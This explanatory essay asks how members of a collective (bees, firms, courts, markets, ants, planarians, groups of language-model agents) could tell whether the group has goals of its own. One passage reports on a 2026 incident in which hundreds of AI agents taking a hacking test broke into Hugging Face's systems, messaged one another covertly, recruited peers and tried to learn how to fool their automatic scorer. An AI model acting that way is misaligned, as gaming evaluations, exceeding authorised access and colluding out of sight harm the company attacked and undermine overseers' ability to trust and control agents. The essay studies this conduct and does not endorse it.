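| Situation | Goal: nest at 35 °C | Goal: brood at 35 °C | Goal: live young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nest with healthy brood | Heats | Heats | Heats |
| Nest without brood | Heats | Lets it cool | Lets it cool |
| Nest with dead brood | Heats | Heats | Lets it cool |

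She could watch healthy colonies for ten winters without getting closer to an answer, but two unusual nights might be enough. If she had 20 candidates and each new situation ruled out half of those remaining, she would need about five situations to find the right one, provided the colony never made a mistake.

This comparison is less reliable when the system can make mistakes. If the colony heats dead brood, it may be pursuing warmth for its own sake, or it may want live young and be unable to tell that these are dead. The beekeeper can help separate these explanations by checking what the workers can detect. In many colonies, workers find dead brood by its smell and remove it. If they had begun to clear some of the cells but kept heating the rest, ignorance would be a less plausible explanation. This check relies on knowledge of the workers' senses as well as the record of what the colony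 did.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh on systems that make no mistakes. Someone who could watch such a system in every possible environment would learn its reward, except for differences that never affect a choice, such as doubling every reward value. No real observer can watch a system in every environment, and a goal that fits its behavior in all the familiar ones may fit only because it usually coincides with the real goal. For example, a firm that seems to want satisfied customers may want their money, and the difference could go unnoticed until a recession.

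### When a member sees only part of the behaviour

All these calculations assume that the observer sees everything the collective does. A member sees only a small part, and the effect depends on what she misses. If she misses situations at random, she loses evidence but has no reason to expect a bias. Suppose the bee sees only two of the ten situations. There is a 62 per cent chance that both are successes, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.8² = 3.24 and raises her probability from 0.10 to 0.26. There is a 36 per cent chance that she sees one success and one failure, which gives a ratio of 0.36 and lowers her probability from 0.10 to 0.04. Two bees in the same colony could easily reach opposite conclusions, so they should pool their records.

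It is worse to miss the circumstances that the collective responds to. An observer who can see the mouse but not the cheese will see the mouse go left half the time and right half the time. She can't predict its turns better than chance, even though it always finds the cheese. Similarly, a bee that can't tell whether distant comb is hot or cold may see workers rush off to fan or to shiver for no apparent reason.

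An observer with a narrow view can also find a real pattern that isn't the important one. Someone who saw only the first ten columns of Dennett's cleanest frame would see almost solid black. That description would compress the dots she saw very well but fail at the eleventh column. Likewise, an employee who has worked at a firm only during a boom may find that "it wants to grow" predicts everything she has seen.

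Selective attention is the most serious source of error. Suppose that a collective has no goal and reaches X half the time, and that a member notices every success but only one failure in four. Out of every eight situations, she will notice four successes and one failure on average, so she should expect to remember eight successes out of ten even without a goal. If the collective had the goal and succeeded 90 per cent of the time, about 97 per cent of the results she remembered would be successes. Once she allows for this, the likelihood ratio for eight remembered successes out of ten falls from 4.4 to 0.09, and the record lowers her probability that the collective has the goal from 0.10 to about 0.01. She can avoid having to guess how many failures she overlooks by choosing the situations in advance and writing down every result.

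## Telling the collective's goals from those of its members

A bee who recorded every result could still be wrong about whose goal she had found. Suppose she finds from her records that something keeps the brood near 35 °C, and that a model with a goal predicts the temperature better than any model without one. The colony may have this goal, or each worker may have only a small goal of her own, as in the theatre crowd.

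A beekeeper could first warm the left half of the brood by 2 °C and cool the right half by 2 °C, so that the average stays at 35 °C. Bees that respond only to the average will do nothing, whereas bees that respond to their own patch will fan on the left and shiver on the right. Fanning and shivering would rule out the possibility that the colony regulates only the average, but not that it regulates every patch.

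Cases where a member works on a problem she can't feel are more revealing. In the 1950s the biologist Martin Lindauer studied the bees that carry water into an overheated nest. A carrier learns whether the nest needs water from how eagerly other workers take her load. If they take it at once, she flies out for more, and if they keep her waiting, she stops. Her own patch of comb may be comfortable, so a tendency to cool it can't explain her flights. But she could be following a simple rule of her own, to fetch water as long as others take it quickly. It is hard to say when a set of such rules amounts to a goal of the colony.

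### Self-organisation and self-governance

In *Self-Organization and Self-Governance* (2010), the philosopher Jenann Ismael distinguishes a collective's goals from those of its members by asking whether the collective brings its information together. In a termite colony, each insect responds to its immediate surroundings. Together, the insects change those surroundings, for example by laying chemical trails, so the state of the colony affects each insect. But no process collects what the termites have detected and uses it to form a plan. Ismael calls this kind of coordination self-organisation.

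Her example of self-governance is a ship. Each member of the crew does one small job, such as taking a sighting or setting a sail, and even the captain doesn't need a complete plan. The crew's readings go onto a map, which the officers use to compare the ship's position with its destination and choose a course. They send out orders, the ship moves, and the next readings show the effect. The map can be a sheet of paper or a pattern spread across many computers, as long as it keeps receiving information and guiding the ship.

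A self-governing system can respond to the same event in different ways, depending on how far it has got towards its goals. A ship may turn north in a west wind on Monday to reach a port, then turn south in the same wind on Tuesday after calling there. Ismael holds that a self-organising system can't do this. Its responses may change slowly with experience, but one ant colony behaves much like another in the same conditions.

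The two kinds of system also differ in how an outsider can influence them. If a government wants a chain of shops to stop selling bullets, it can give one order to the head office. An ant colony has no head office, and neither does a free market, which Ismael counts as pure self-organisation. Most real organisations are a mixture of the two kinds.

An employee could use both signs, by checking whether the firm's response to a lost customer depends on the firm's progress towards some target, and by tracing the instructions she receives back to a plan or budget. A bee has no document to look for, so she would have to find out whether the colony responds differently to the same heat depending on what has happened to it before, and she might not live long enough to do so.

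Ismael argues mainly against Dennett, who sees no sharp boundary between systems that literally have goals and those we only describe as if they did. She replies that when we say a ship is choosing a course, we describe a process that really takes place on board, whereas nothing in a termite colony corresponds to weighing a decision. She concludes that self-organising systems "do not have goals of their own".

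This is a good reason to count the ship, but a weaker one to exclude the colony. A hive that switches from fanning to carrying water corrects a departure by another means, whether or not anything in it resembles a map. Ismael also allows a map to be spread throughout a system, so a member can't easily be sure that none exists. Someone who looked closely at a brain would see only cells responding to their neighbours. Finding a map is therefore strong evidence that a goal belongs to the whole, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

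### Three judges and a contract

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group is an agent in its own right if it has states that work like beliefs and goals and can act on the two together. Their best-known argument for treating a group's views as distinct from its members' starts from a puzzle about voting that legal scholars noticed in courts.

Three judges have to decide whether a defendant owes damages. By law, he must pay if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke its terms.

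| | Valid contract? | Terms broken? | Must he pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's findings contradict one another even though each judge's views are consistent. Two of the three judges find that there was a contract, two find that the defendant broke its terms, and two find that he owes nothing. If each judge were equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on the first two questions, this would happen in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9 per cent. In a very large group it would happen about a quarter of the time.

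List and Pettit proved in 2002 that a voting procedure will sometimes produce inconsistent or incomplete answers if it accepts every consistent set of votes, treats all voters equally, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. A court can stay consistent by voting on the first two questions and deducing the answer to the third. It will then order the defendant to pay, although two of its three judges think he shouldn't.

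A group can even choose something that all its members oppose. In one of Pettit's examples, the workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to buy it if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. One of the three workers doubts that the danger is serious, another that the device works and the third that they can afford it, so all three oppose the purchase. But a majority of two to one accepts each condition, so the company will buy the device if it votes on the conditions separately.

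An individualist, who thinks that facts about people explain everything a group does, would reply that the workers cast the votes and that they adopted the rule because they wanted consistent decisions. On this view, a spreadsheet would combine the votes in the same way, and anyone who knows the votes and the rule can predict the purchase without supposing that the company wants anything.

List and Pettit accept that the members' attitudes and the procedure together fix the group's attitudes, but they argue that one can't infer the group's view on a question from its members' views on that question. This matters more when the votes take place at different times. If the court rules on the contract in January and on its terms in March, then in May it has to order payment because of those recorded rulings. The records serve some of the same functions as the ship's map.

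The paradox shows that a group's judgement can differ from every member's, but an individualist could rightly object that this alone does not show the group has a goal. Having a goal also requires correcting course when something goes wrong. A company would provide better evidence if it noticed the danger return, found the device out of stock and looked for another, while its workers still privately opposed the expense.

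### Markets of rational people

Economists warn against inferring that a group has goals because its members do. A market made up of rational people may not behave like one rational person, even when it has only two shoppers.

Ann and Ben have £12 each. Ann buys up to six fish and spends whatever is left on bread. Ben buys up to six loaves and spends whatever is left on fish. On the first day a loaf costs £2 and a fish £1, and on the second day the prices are swapped.

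| | Bread £2, fish £1 | Bread £1, fish £2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 loaves, 6 fish | 0 loaves, 6 fish |
| Ben | 6 loaves, 0 fish | 6 loaves, 3 fish |
| Together | 9 loaves, 6 fish | 6 loaves, 9 fish |

Ann and Ben each follow a clear order of preference. Suppose a single shopper with £24 a day made their combined purchases. On the first day she spent £24 on nine loaves and six fish when she could have bought six loaves and nine fish for £21, so she must prefer the basket with more loaves. On the second day she spent £24 on six loaves and nine fish, although nine loaves and six fish would have cost her £21. No fixed set of preferences explains both choices.

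In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that the rationality of a market's members puts few limits on the market's total excess demand, which is what people want to buy at given prices minus what they have to sell. The total has to change continuously with prices and depend only on relative prices, and the value of what people want to buy has to equal the value of what they offer. If there are at least as many people as goods, and no price is close to zero, then for any pattern that meets these conditions, there is some set of rational people who would produce it.

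Some economic theories replace a whole economy with one imaginary consumer, and sometimes her choices do match the market's total at every price. *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992), by the economist Alan Kirman, shows that even then she may prefer one situation to another when every real person in the market prefers the second. A member who inferred what the market "wants" from its purchases could therefore name something that nobody in it wants. An individualist would call this a reason not to speak of the market's wants at all.

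The theorem allows some markets to behave like one person. W. M. Gorman showed in 1953 that a market does so if everyone in it would spend an extra pound in the same way. In 1962 Gary Becker pointed out that a market can also look rational when its members are not. Suppose a thousand shoppers each divide £12 between bread and fish at random. On average they spend half on bread, so they buy about 3,000 loaves when bread costs £2 and 6,000 when it costs £1. A rational shopper who always spent half her money on bread would change her purchases in the same way. Orderly total demand and rational members are therefore both poor evidence that a single mind is behind the market.

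### One goal-seeker in place of many

A more direct approach is to ask whether treating the group as one goal-seeker predicts what will happen when someone interferes with it. Jørgensen and colleagues base a definition on this. The methods described earlier score how well a goal predicts a single system's behaviour, and theirs does the same for several systems at once.

They begin with two causal models. The detailed model contains every member, what each wants and how their choices affect one another. The simpler model has one decision-maker in place of the group. A translation connects the two, so that each combination of members' actions corresponds to an action of the group, and each change to the members or their surroundings corresponds to a change in the simpler model. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if, for every change *y* that the translation covers,

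translation of (members' behaviour after *y*) = group's behaviour after (translation of *y*)

A road map meets a similar standard. It leaves out the houses, but if someone closes a bridge and crosses it out on the map, the best route on the map is still the best route on the ground. The group then counts as a collective agent if the single decision-maker in the simpler model chooses rationally for some goal and would change how it chooses in some other circumstances. The second condition rules out the empty goal.

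Their main example is an actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The actor chooses an action, and its payoff is the reward that the critic predicts for that action. The critic's payoff depends only on how accurate its predictions are, so neither part has the actual reward as its goal.

Suppose there are two actions, Left and Right. Left leads to a room with a 90 per cent chance of a reward one time in five, and otherwise to a room with a 10 per cent chance. Right leads to the better room four times in five. An accurate critic predicts

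Left: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Right: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

and the actor goes right. If an experimenter swaps the rewards in the two rooms, the critic's predictions swap too, and the actor goes left. A single agent that wanted the reward would have made the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the match holds for any chances of reaching the rooms and any chances of a reward, so the pair counts as one agent whose goal is the reward.

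People can end up in the same arrangement. If a firm pays a salesman according to an analyst's forecast of profits, and pays the analyst for accurate forecasts, the two together will pursue profit even though neither is paid for it. But the simpler model leaves out the critic, so it can't predict what will happen if someone tampers with it. A member who plans to interfere with the analyst therefore needs the detailed model.

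Two members who share a goal may still not form one agent, because that can also depend on how they reason. In another of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. They are like two friends who have to pick a café without talking and would both enjoy the second one more. If each expects the other at the first café, neither gains by going elsewhere, so they may keep meeting there. One person who controlled both friends would always choose the second café, so a single-agent model fails to predict that they could meet at the first. The model does predict their behavior if each friend chooses as though the other will adapt to her choice.

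### When the members can't form an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a proposition that rules out a collective agent in some cases. It has three conditions:

- The simpler model is a valid abstraction, and for every setting of its parts there is some change to the members and their surroundings that would bring it about.
- The translation never merges different states of the things that directly inform the group's choice.
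- Each member's way of choosing stays the same whatever happens to the way the rest of the system works.

If all three conditions hold, the group is an agent only in the trivial sense. The proof starts with any two sets of circumstances in the simpler model and the real changes that produce each one. By the third condition, the members choose in the same way in both. The translation hides no differences in what the members respond to, so the group must also choose in the same way in both. The group's way of choosing therefore never changes, whereas a true agent's would.

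The second condition is needed because merging can create a false appearance of change. Suppose that bees heat the nest when its centre is cold but not when only its edge is cold, and an observer records both cases as "cold". If 80 per cent of cold spells reach the centre in winter but only 30 per cent do in autumn, the colony will seem to respond to cold much more often in winter, even though each bee follows the same rule in both seasons.

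The third condition set by Jørgensen and colleagues requires a system to change its rule when the rule stops serving the goal. Suppose every worker in the hive shivers when her patch is cold, and would keep shivering even if an experimenter rigged the nest so that shivering turned on a cooler. The workers' rule would be fixed, so the colony would not be an agent by this definition, even if it met the other conditions. It would still pass the correction test in an ordinary nest, where shivering corrects the temperature.

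### Five countries and a thousand citizens

To see how the definition works with many members, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. The smallest had 99 and the largest 412. Each country decides by a vote how much pollution, *q*, to produce. A citizen gains from her own country's pollution up to a point and suffers from the world total, *Q*:

payoff = *a* × *q* − *b* × *q*² − *d* × *Q*²

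The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* differ from one citizen to the next. The simpler model has no citizens. It treats each country as one agent with a payoff of the same form, using *A*, *B* and *D* for the country. Such an agent does best where a little more pollution would bring as much harm as benefit, which gives

*q* = *A* / (2*B*) − (*D* / *B*) × *Q*

If *A*/*B* is 10 and *D*/*B* is 0.5 for each of two countries, the equations balance when each produces 2.5 units of pollution, for a total of 5. If a tax lowers *A*/*B* to 6 in the first country, its pollution falls to 1. The second country then raises its pollution to 3, because the lower total makes extra pollution less harmful.

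In the simulation, taxes or campaigns reduced the value of *a* for individual citizens. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate them into changes in the countries' *A*/*B*. The simpler model then predicted the pollution after 500 new changes. The researchers compared its average error, summed over the five countries, with that of a baseline that always predicted the pollution without any change.

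| How each country votes | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting asks citizens to report their preferences and uses payments to give them a reason to be honest. It then picks the pollution level with the highest total payoff for the country's citizens. The sum of the citizens' payoffs has the same form as the country's payoff, so a country model was guaranteed to fit, and the small error comes from learning the translation. Median voting, which picks the level that half of the citizens would like to raise and half to lower, is more informative because the country acted almost like one agent even though nothing guaranteed that it would.

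Under the random dictator rule, a citizen drawn by lot decides for each country. The model did badly partly because the draw is unpredictable. If the dictator were permanent, each country would behave exactly like a single agent, but the goal would be the dictator's. So the method can show that a group acts as one agent without showing that the goal belongs to the group.

Every change in the simulation worked by altering what citizens wanted, and the countries' goals changed with those preferences. There would be better reason to think a firm had a goal of its own if it kept the same target after all its staff had come to want something else.

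### What a member would need to know

The researchers had full access to their simulation, including each citizen's preferences, and could run as many experiments as they liked. They present it as a proof of concept that puts simplicity before realism. A member of a real group would have to decide who belongs to the group and how its members' actions combine. She would also need records of many changes that did not depend on what the group was doing, and a rough idea of how each change affected the other members.

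A citizen can use part of this method herself. To estimate *D*/*B* for a country, the researchers made ten changes that left its own citizens alone, and plotted the country's pollution against the world total. A citizen of the second country in the example above could do this with two observations. When the total fell from 5 to 4, her country's pollution rose from 2.5 to 3, so *D*/*B* is 0.5. She can predict that if the total falls to 3, her country will produce 3.5.

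A correct prediction would not prove that her country is one agent. If its citizens each polluted separately, with payoffs like those above, their combined pollution would also fall in a straight line as the world total rose. The line would be less steep, though, because each citizen would count only the harm to herself. Suppose there are 100 identical citizens with *d*/*b* = 0.00005. Acting separately, they would cut their combined pollution by 100 × 0.00005 = 0.005 for every extra unit in the world total. A country that chose for all of them would count the harm to all 100 when setting each person's pollution, and would cut their combined pollution by 0.5 for every extra unit.

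Members acting for themselves ignore much of the harm they do to one another, as drivers do in a traffic jam. If a member finds that her collective reliably limits this harm more than each member's self-interest would explain, something is taking several members' interests into account. It may be the members' kindness, a rule they agreed on, or the collective itself. To use the size of the effect as evidence, she has to know something about what each member would do out of self-interest alone.

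### Ants that choose better together

Researchers can tell an ant colony's goals from those of its workers by giving the same problem to single workers and to whole colonies. Rock ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in colonies small enough to fit in a crack or an acorn, and they have to choose a new nest when theirs breaks. In 2011, Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt used this choice to study the decoy effect, an error that people also make. Ants prefer dark nests with narrow entrances. Suppose one site is darker and another has a narrower entrance. A decoy is a third site that is clearly worse than the first but not clearly worse than the second. No ant or colony should choose the decoy, but its presence can make the first site look better.

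According to *Transients as the Basis for Information Flow in Complex Adaptive Systems*, single workers fell for the decoy, but colonies of the same ants didn't. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (2026) adds that too many options impair the choices of single ants but not those of colonies. It also reports that colonies did better than single ants on a difficult perceptual task but worse on an easy one.

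The colony's advantage may come from most of its workers never comparing the sites. An ant in a colony often visits only one site and either recruits others to it or doesn't. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* attributes colonies' choices to workers that accept any site above some standard. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, found that colonies of another ant, *Myrmica kotokui*, preferred the better of two options, and that their workers' thresholds varied.

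Suppose 100 worker ants have standards spread evenly from 1 to 100. A site of quality 60 satisfies 60 of them and a site of quality 70 satisfies 70, so the better site gets more support even though no ant has compared the two. Adding a decoy of quality 50 doesn't change either number, but it could change the choice of an ant that had to visit all three sites and compare them.

Recruitment then turns a small lead into a decision, because ants at a site bring more ants to it. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, modelled such groups and found that the chance of picking the best option depends heavily on how strongly members follow one another. If they follow too strongly, the group can choose whichever site got a few early visitors by luck. The best strength depends on the number of options, so a group tuned for two sites may change its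 preference when a third appears. Nicolis and colleagues therefore attribute both the sensible and the apparently irrational choices of groups to this feedback.

These experiments show that studying a member is a poor way to learn about her collective. An ant who studied her own choices would find them easy to distort, and she would be wrong to conclude the same about the colony's. But the ant and the colony have the same goal here, which is to find a good nest. The colony chooses more reliably, and perhaps ranks sites consistently.

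The same is true of a contest between ants and people in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Tabea Dreyer, Ofer Feinerman and colleagues, 2024). Both had to move a large T-shaped load through two narrow gaps in a maze. The researchers scaled the maze to the size of the participants, and compared single ants with groups of about 7 and about 80, and single people with groups of 6 to 9 and of 26. In some trials they stopped the people from speaking or gesturing, since ants can't do so either.

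Individual people did much better than individual ants. But larger groups of ants did better than smaller ones, while groups of people did no better than individuals, and did worse when they couldn't communicate. The large groups of ants kept moving in one direction after they hit a wall, and often slid along it until they found the gap. This persistence worked as a short-term memory that no single ant had. The groups of people who couldn't communicate tended to settle on the most obvious route, which was a dead end.

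The load smelled of food and every ant was pulling it towards home, so the group's goal was also each ant's goal. To find a goal that belonged only to the group, an experimenter would need a load that the group kept moving after each ant, tested separately, had lost interest in it.

### Groups of language models

Researchers can look inside artificial groups more easily. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) studied programs built on the language models behind chatbots as they played a guessing game in groups of ten. Each program names a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The programs can't communicate or see one another's guesses, and they don't know how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

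Agents that all reason alike will often get stuck. If the target is 374 and all ten guess 37, the total is 370, which is too low. If all ten then guess 38, the total is 380, which is too high. They can succeed only by guessing differently from one another, for example if six stay at 37 and four move to 38.

Riedl measured this kind of coordination with "synergy", which is information that several parts provide together but not separately. A staircase light with a switch on each floor is a simple case. If the light is on whenever the switches are in different positions, then seeing one switch reveals nothing about the light, and seeing both reveals everything. One of Riedl's tests compares how well the group's present error *V* predicts its next error with how well the agents' separate guesses *X* do:

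*S* = *I*(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ now; *V* next)

Here *I* is the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. If the group's error gives 0.5 bits and the ten guesses give 0.03 bits each, *S* is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The test can miss synergy when all the agents carry the same information, because the formula subtracts that information ten times.

Riedl's main experiment used 600 groups of agents running GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. A third of the groups received only the rules. In another third, each agent also received an invented personality. In the last third, agents received the rules, a personality and an instruction to think about what others might do. Riedl found synergy in all three conditions, but only the instruction to think about others made the guesses of small sets of agents informative about the group's next error. The agents in those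 groups also differed from one another more consistently, as if they had settled into roles.

The success rate, however, did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Synergy alone did not predict success, but success was associated with a combination of synergy and redundancy, which is information that several agents share. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) takes this as evidence that a group needs both a common direction and different contributions. Riedl adds that synergy also occurs in very simple systems and doesn't imply sophisticated thought, and that the results come from a single game.

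A member of one of these groups would have had little chance of detecting the synergy. Tested individually, only about 3.5 per cent of the groups gave a result below the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, no more than expected by chance. The evidence comes from combining the groups. If 600 groups each gave a *p*-value of 0.2, none would be convincing alone, but together they would be overwhelming. The synergy, where it exists, concerns how the agents coordinate toward a shared goal, which Riedl had given each of them in the instructions.

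A much larger case arose by accident in July 2026, when some 700 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' messages and recorded reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents in the test found a way to exchange messages. Similar individual goals can explain most of what they did. Each agent wanted a passing score, and a general way to fool the automatic scorer would have helped them all. According to Greenblatt (2026), a summary with the same title, their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. Other behaviour looks more like the pursuit of a shared goal. One agent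 handed out about a tenth of all assignments in its active periods, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for what they called the "collective". But recruiters often chose agents that had little of their budget left or believed their own score was already lost, so these agents had little to lose. METR also found a general inclination to help "peers", a goal each agent could have separately. The records therefore show close cooperation between agents with similar goals, but are only weak evidence of a goal that belonged to the group. Stronger evidence would be a project that agents kept up, at real sacrifice to themselves, after learning that it could no longer help any of them pass.

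## Finding the stored target and changing it

An investigator who found where a collective stores its target could change the target and leave everything else alone. In a house, someone can easily turn the thermostat from 20 °C to 17 °C, and the same thermometer and furnace will then hold the rooms at 17 °C. Opening a window instead would also cool the house, but the furnace would heat it back toward 20 °C.

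The evidence is stronger if the investigator picks the new setting at random. Suppose the dial has ten settings and the house settles at the chosen temperature three times in a row. If the dial had no effect and every temperature were equally likely, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,000. Biologists have come closest to such an experiment with flatworms.

### Worms that grow two heads

Planarians are flatworms that can rebuild themselves from small pieces. If someone cuts off a planarian's head and tail, the trunk grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back, and then stops growing. Levin's group calls the anatomy at which growth stops the "target morphology".

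Oviedo, Morokuma and colleagues (2009), in *Long-range Neural and Gap Junction Protein-mediated Cues Control Polarity During Planarian Regeneration*, disturbed this process by blocking gap junctions, the channels between cells that also hide where a signal came from. They soaked pieces of the planarian *Dugesia japonica* in octanol, an alcohol that closes the channels, and many pieces grew a second head where the tail should have been. Silencing the genes for three of the channel proteins had the same effect, so octanol probably didn't cause the second head in some other way. The octanol left the worms' tissues within a day, but when the researchers later cut off both heads in plain water, the trunks grew two heads again.

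In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) studied the treated worms that seemed unaffected. They cut out the trunks of worms from a single clone, kept them in octanol for three days and moved them to spring water. After three weeks, a quarter had two heads and nearly three-quarters looked normal. The researchers then cut the worms again under various conditions.

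| Worm before cutting | Treatment after cutting | Result | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Octanol | 25% two heads, 72% one head, 3% no eyes | Nearly 600 |
| Two heads | Plain water | 100% two heads | 100 |
| One head, after octanol | Plain water | 23% two heads | 155 |
| One head, after octanol | Octanol again | 24.5% two heads | 439 |
| Two heads | Solvent only | 100% two heads | 102 |
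| Two heads | SCH-28080, a drug that alters cell voltage | 34% one head | 102 |
| One head, after octanol | SCH-28080 | 1% two heads | 100 |

About 36 of the 155 pieces cut from normal-looking worms grew two heads in plain water, some of them from worms cut eight weeks after their first operation. Untreated pieces of that size don't grow two heads, which suggests that the treatment had affected worms that looked normal. Durant and colleagues call these normal-looking worms "cryptic". Two neighbouring pieces of the same worm could turn out differently, so the outcome was not fixed in advance for the whole worm.

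A cryptic worm has one head, so its present anatomy can't fully determine what it will build. The researchers looked for differences between cryptic and untreated worms in mature head tissue, the activity of an early head gene and a tail gene, and the distribution of dividing cells. The worms were similar in all of these, though some comparisons used only five or ten animals.

Cryptic worms did differ from normal worms electrically. Every cell has a voltage across its membrane, with the inside usually negative. A fluorescent dye showed that this voltage is weaker at the head of a normal worm than at its tail. In cryptic worms it was also weak at the tail, as if the worm had a head there. The drug SCH-28080 strengthens the voltage by blocking a pump that moves ions across the membrane. It turned about a third of the two-headed worms back into one-headed worms, and these kept growing one head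 through at least four more rounds of cutting without the drug.

This is close to turning the dial down and back up, with the same genes throughout. But the dye reached only the outermost layers of cells, and the voltage measurements concentrated on cryptic worms that later grew two heads. To show that the voltage pattern is the record, researchers would need to measure it in all the worms beforehand and predict which would grow a second head. Their predictions would have to be right more than 77 per cent of the time, which is the accuracy of always predicting one head.

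Octanol doesn't always have a lasting effect. In another planarian species, it produced heads shaped like those of other species, but the worms remodelled them to the normal shape within weeks, according to *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*. The treatment seems to have disturbed how the head was built without changing the shape that the worm eventually returns to.

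### A record or a switch?

Durant and colleagues describe the voltage pattern as a memory, but they also call it a bistable switch, which is a system with two stable states. A switch can stay changed without containing a description of anything. A simple example is a quantity *x* that changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³

The variable *x* can rest at −1 or +1. If something pushes it from −1 to −0.2, it returns to −1, but if something pushes it to +0.2, it moves on to +1 and stays there. Suppose −1 stands for "tail at the back" and +1 for "head at the back". A brief dose of octanol could push *x* far enough from −1 that it settles at +1, and the worm would grow two heads from then on, even though nothing in it compared its body with a plan.

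Several findings favour this reading. Many different disturbances produce two heads. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* lists an ion-channel drug and drugs that interfere with chemical signals between nerve cells. *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel* adds the loss of the protein β-catenin, and reports four two-headed worms from a single untreated culture. It's easier to see how so many causes could trip one switch than how each could write the same new plan. SCH-28080 can also leave normal worms with no head, so it may have returned two-headed worms to normal by suppressing one head rather than by restoring a plan.

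The record may be anatomical rather than electrical. *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* proposes that nerve fibres carry growth signals in a particular direction, and that the overall direction of the fibres in a piece determines which end becomes the head. In a two-headed worm, fibres would run from the middle towards both ends, and the trunk would regrow two heads because this arrangement survived the cut. This explains the two-headed worms well, but not the cryptic ones, unless their nerves also differ in some way nobody has noticed.

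A switch with only two positions doesn't explain the cryptic worms either, because worms come in three lasting kinds: some always regrow one head, some always regrow two, and the cryptic ones regrow two about a quarter of the time. Durant and colleagues suggest that a signal from the front of a normal worm keeps the back from becoming a head. In a cryptic worm, the weak voltage at the tail blocks this signal, so after a cut the head-building and tail-building processes compete. On this account, a cryptic worm has lost an instruction rather than gained a plan for two heads.

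The worm may be pursuing a goal on either reading, because it replaces missing parts and stops when it has finished. What is uncertain is whether it has a separate record of that goal. Rorot (2026), in *Looking for keys in model organisms*, treats the mapping of cell voltages onto "information" as a provisional sketch, useful for suggesting experiments but with gaps still to fill. Three experiments could help to fill them:

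- Write something new. A switch has a few fixed positions, whereas a record should be able to specify many outcomes, such as a head at any point that the experimenter chooses.
- Change the voltage pattern without changing the nerves, and the nerves without changing the voltage pattern, to see which the new anatomy follows.
- Block the usual way of building a second head, and see whether the worm builds one by another route.

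Deer antlers may involve a more detailed record than the worms do. Levin cites reports that a wound at one place on an antler leads to an extra branch at the same place in later years, even though the deer sheds the whole antler in between. Because the wound could be almost anywhere, a record with only two possible states couldn't store its location. But a lasting change at a matching spot in the stump, which the deer keeps, might store it without any plan of the whole antler.

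### Does every controller need a model?

A member that finds its system regulating something well can't be sure that the system contains a model of what it regulates. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, the builder of the homeostat, published a theorem in 1970 under the title *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, but the title isn't true in the ordinary sense.

In the theorem, a system is in some state *S*, a regulator takes an action *R*, and the two together determine an outcome *Z*. A regulator is good if the outcome varies as little as possible, which Conant and Ashby measure by its entropy:

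*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) × log₂ *p*(*z*)

They prove that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state, so that *R* = *h*(*S*) for some fixed rule *h*. This rule is the "model" in the title.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose cool and mild days are equally common, and a resting colony's brood is at 30 °C on cool days and 35 °C on mild ones. Shivering adds 5 °C and fanning removes 5 °C. If the bees shiver on every cool day, but rest on half the mild days and fan on the other half, the brood is at 35 °C on three-quarters of days and 30 °C on the rest, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. If they always rest on mild days, the brood is always at 35 °C and the entropy is zero. In general, a regulator that mixes actions with different outcomes can lower the entropy by shifting towards the more common outcome. Mixing actions with the same outcome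 doesn't change the entropy, so the simplest regulator doesn't mix them.

The researcher John Wentworth complained in 2021 that this is far less than the title claims. A fixed rule for responding to a state needn't describe how the system works. If a beekeeper insulated the hive so well that the weather made no difference, the best regulator could do nothing all year, and doing nothing would count as a model of the weather. The theorem also contains no target. Bees that rested on cool days and fanned on mild ones would keep the brood too cold, at 30 °C every day, and still get the same perfect score of zero. Wentworth proved a stronger version for regulators that have to store what they observe before they know which of many tasks they will face. Such a regulator must keep everything in its observations that is relevant to the state of the system.

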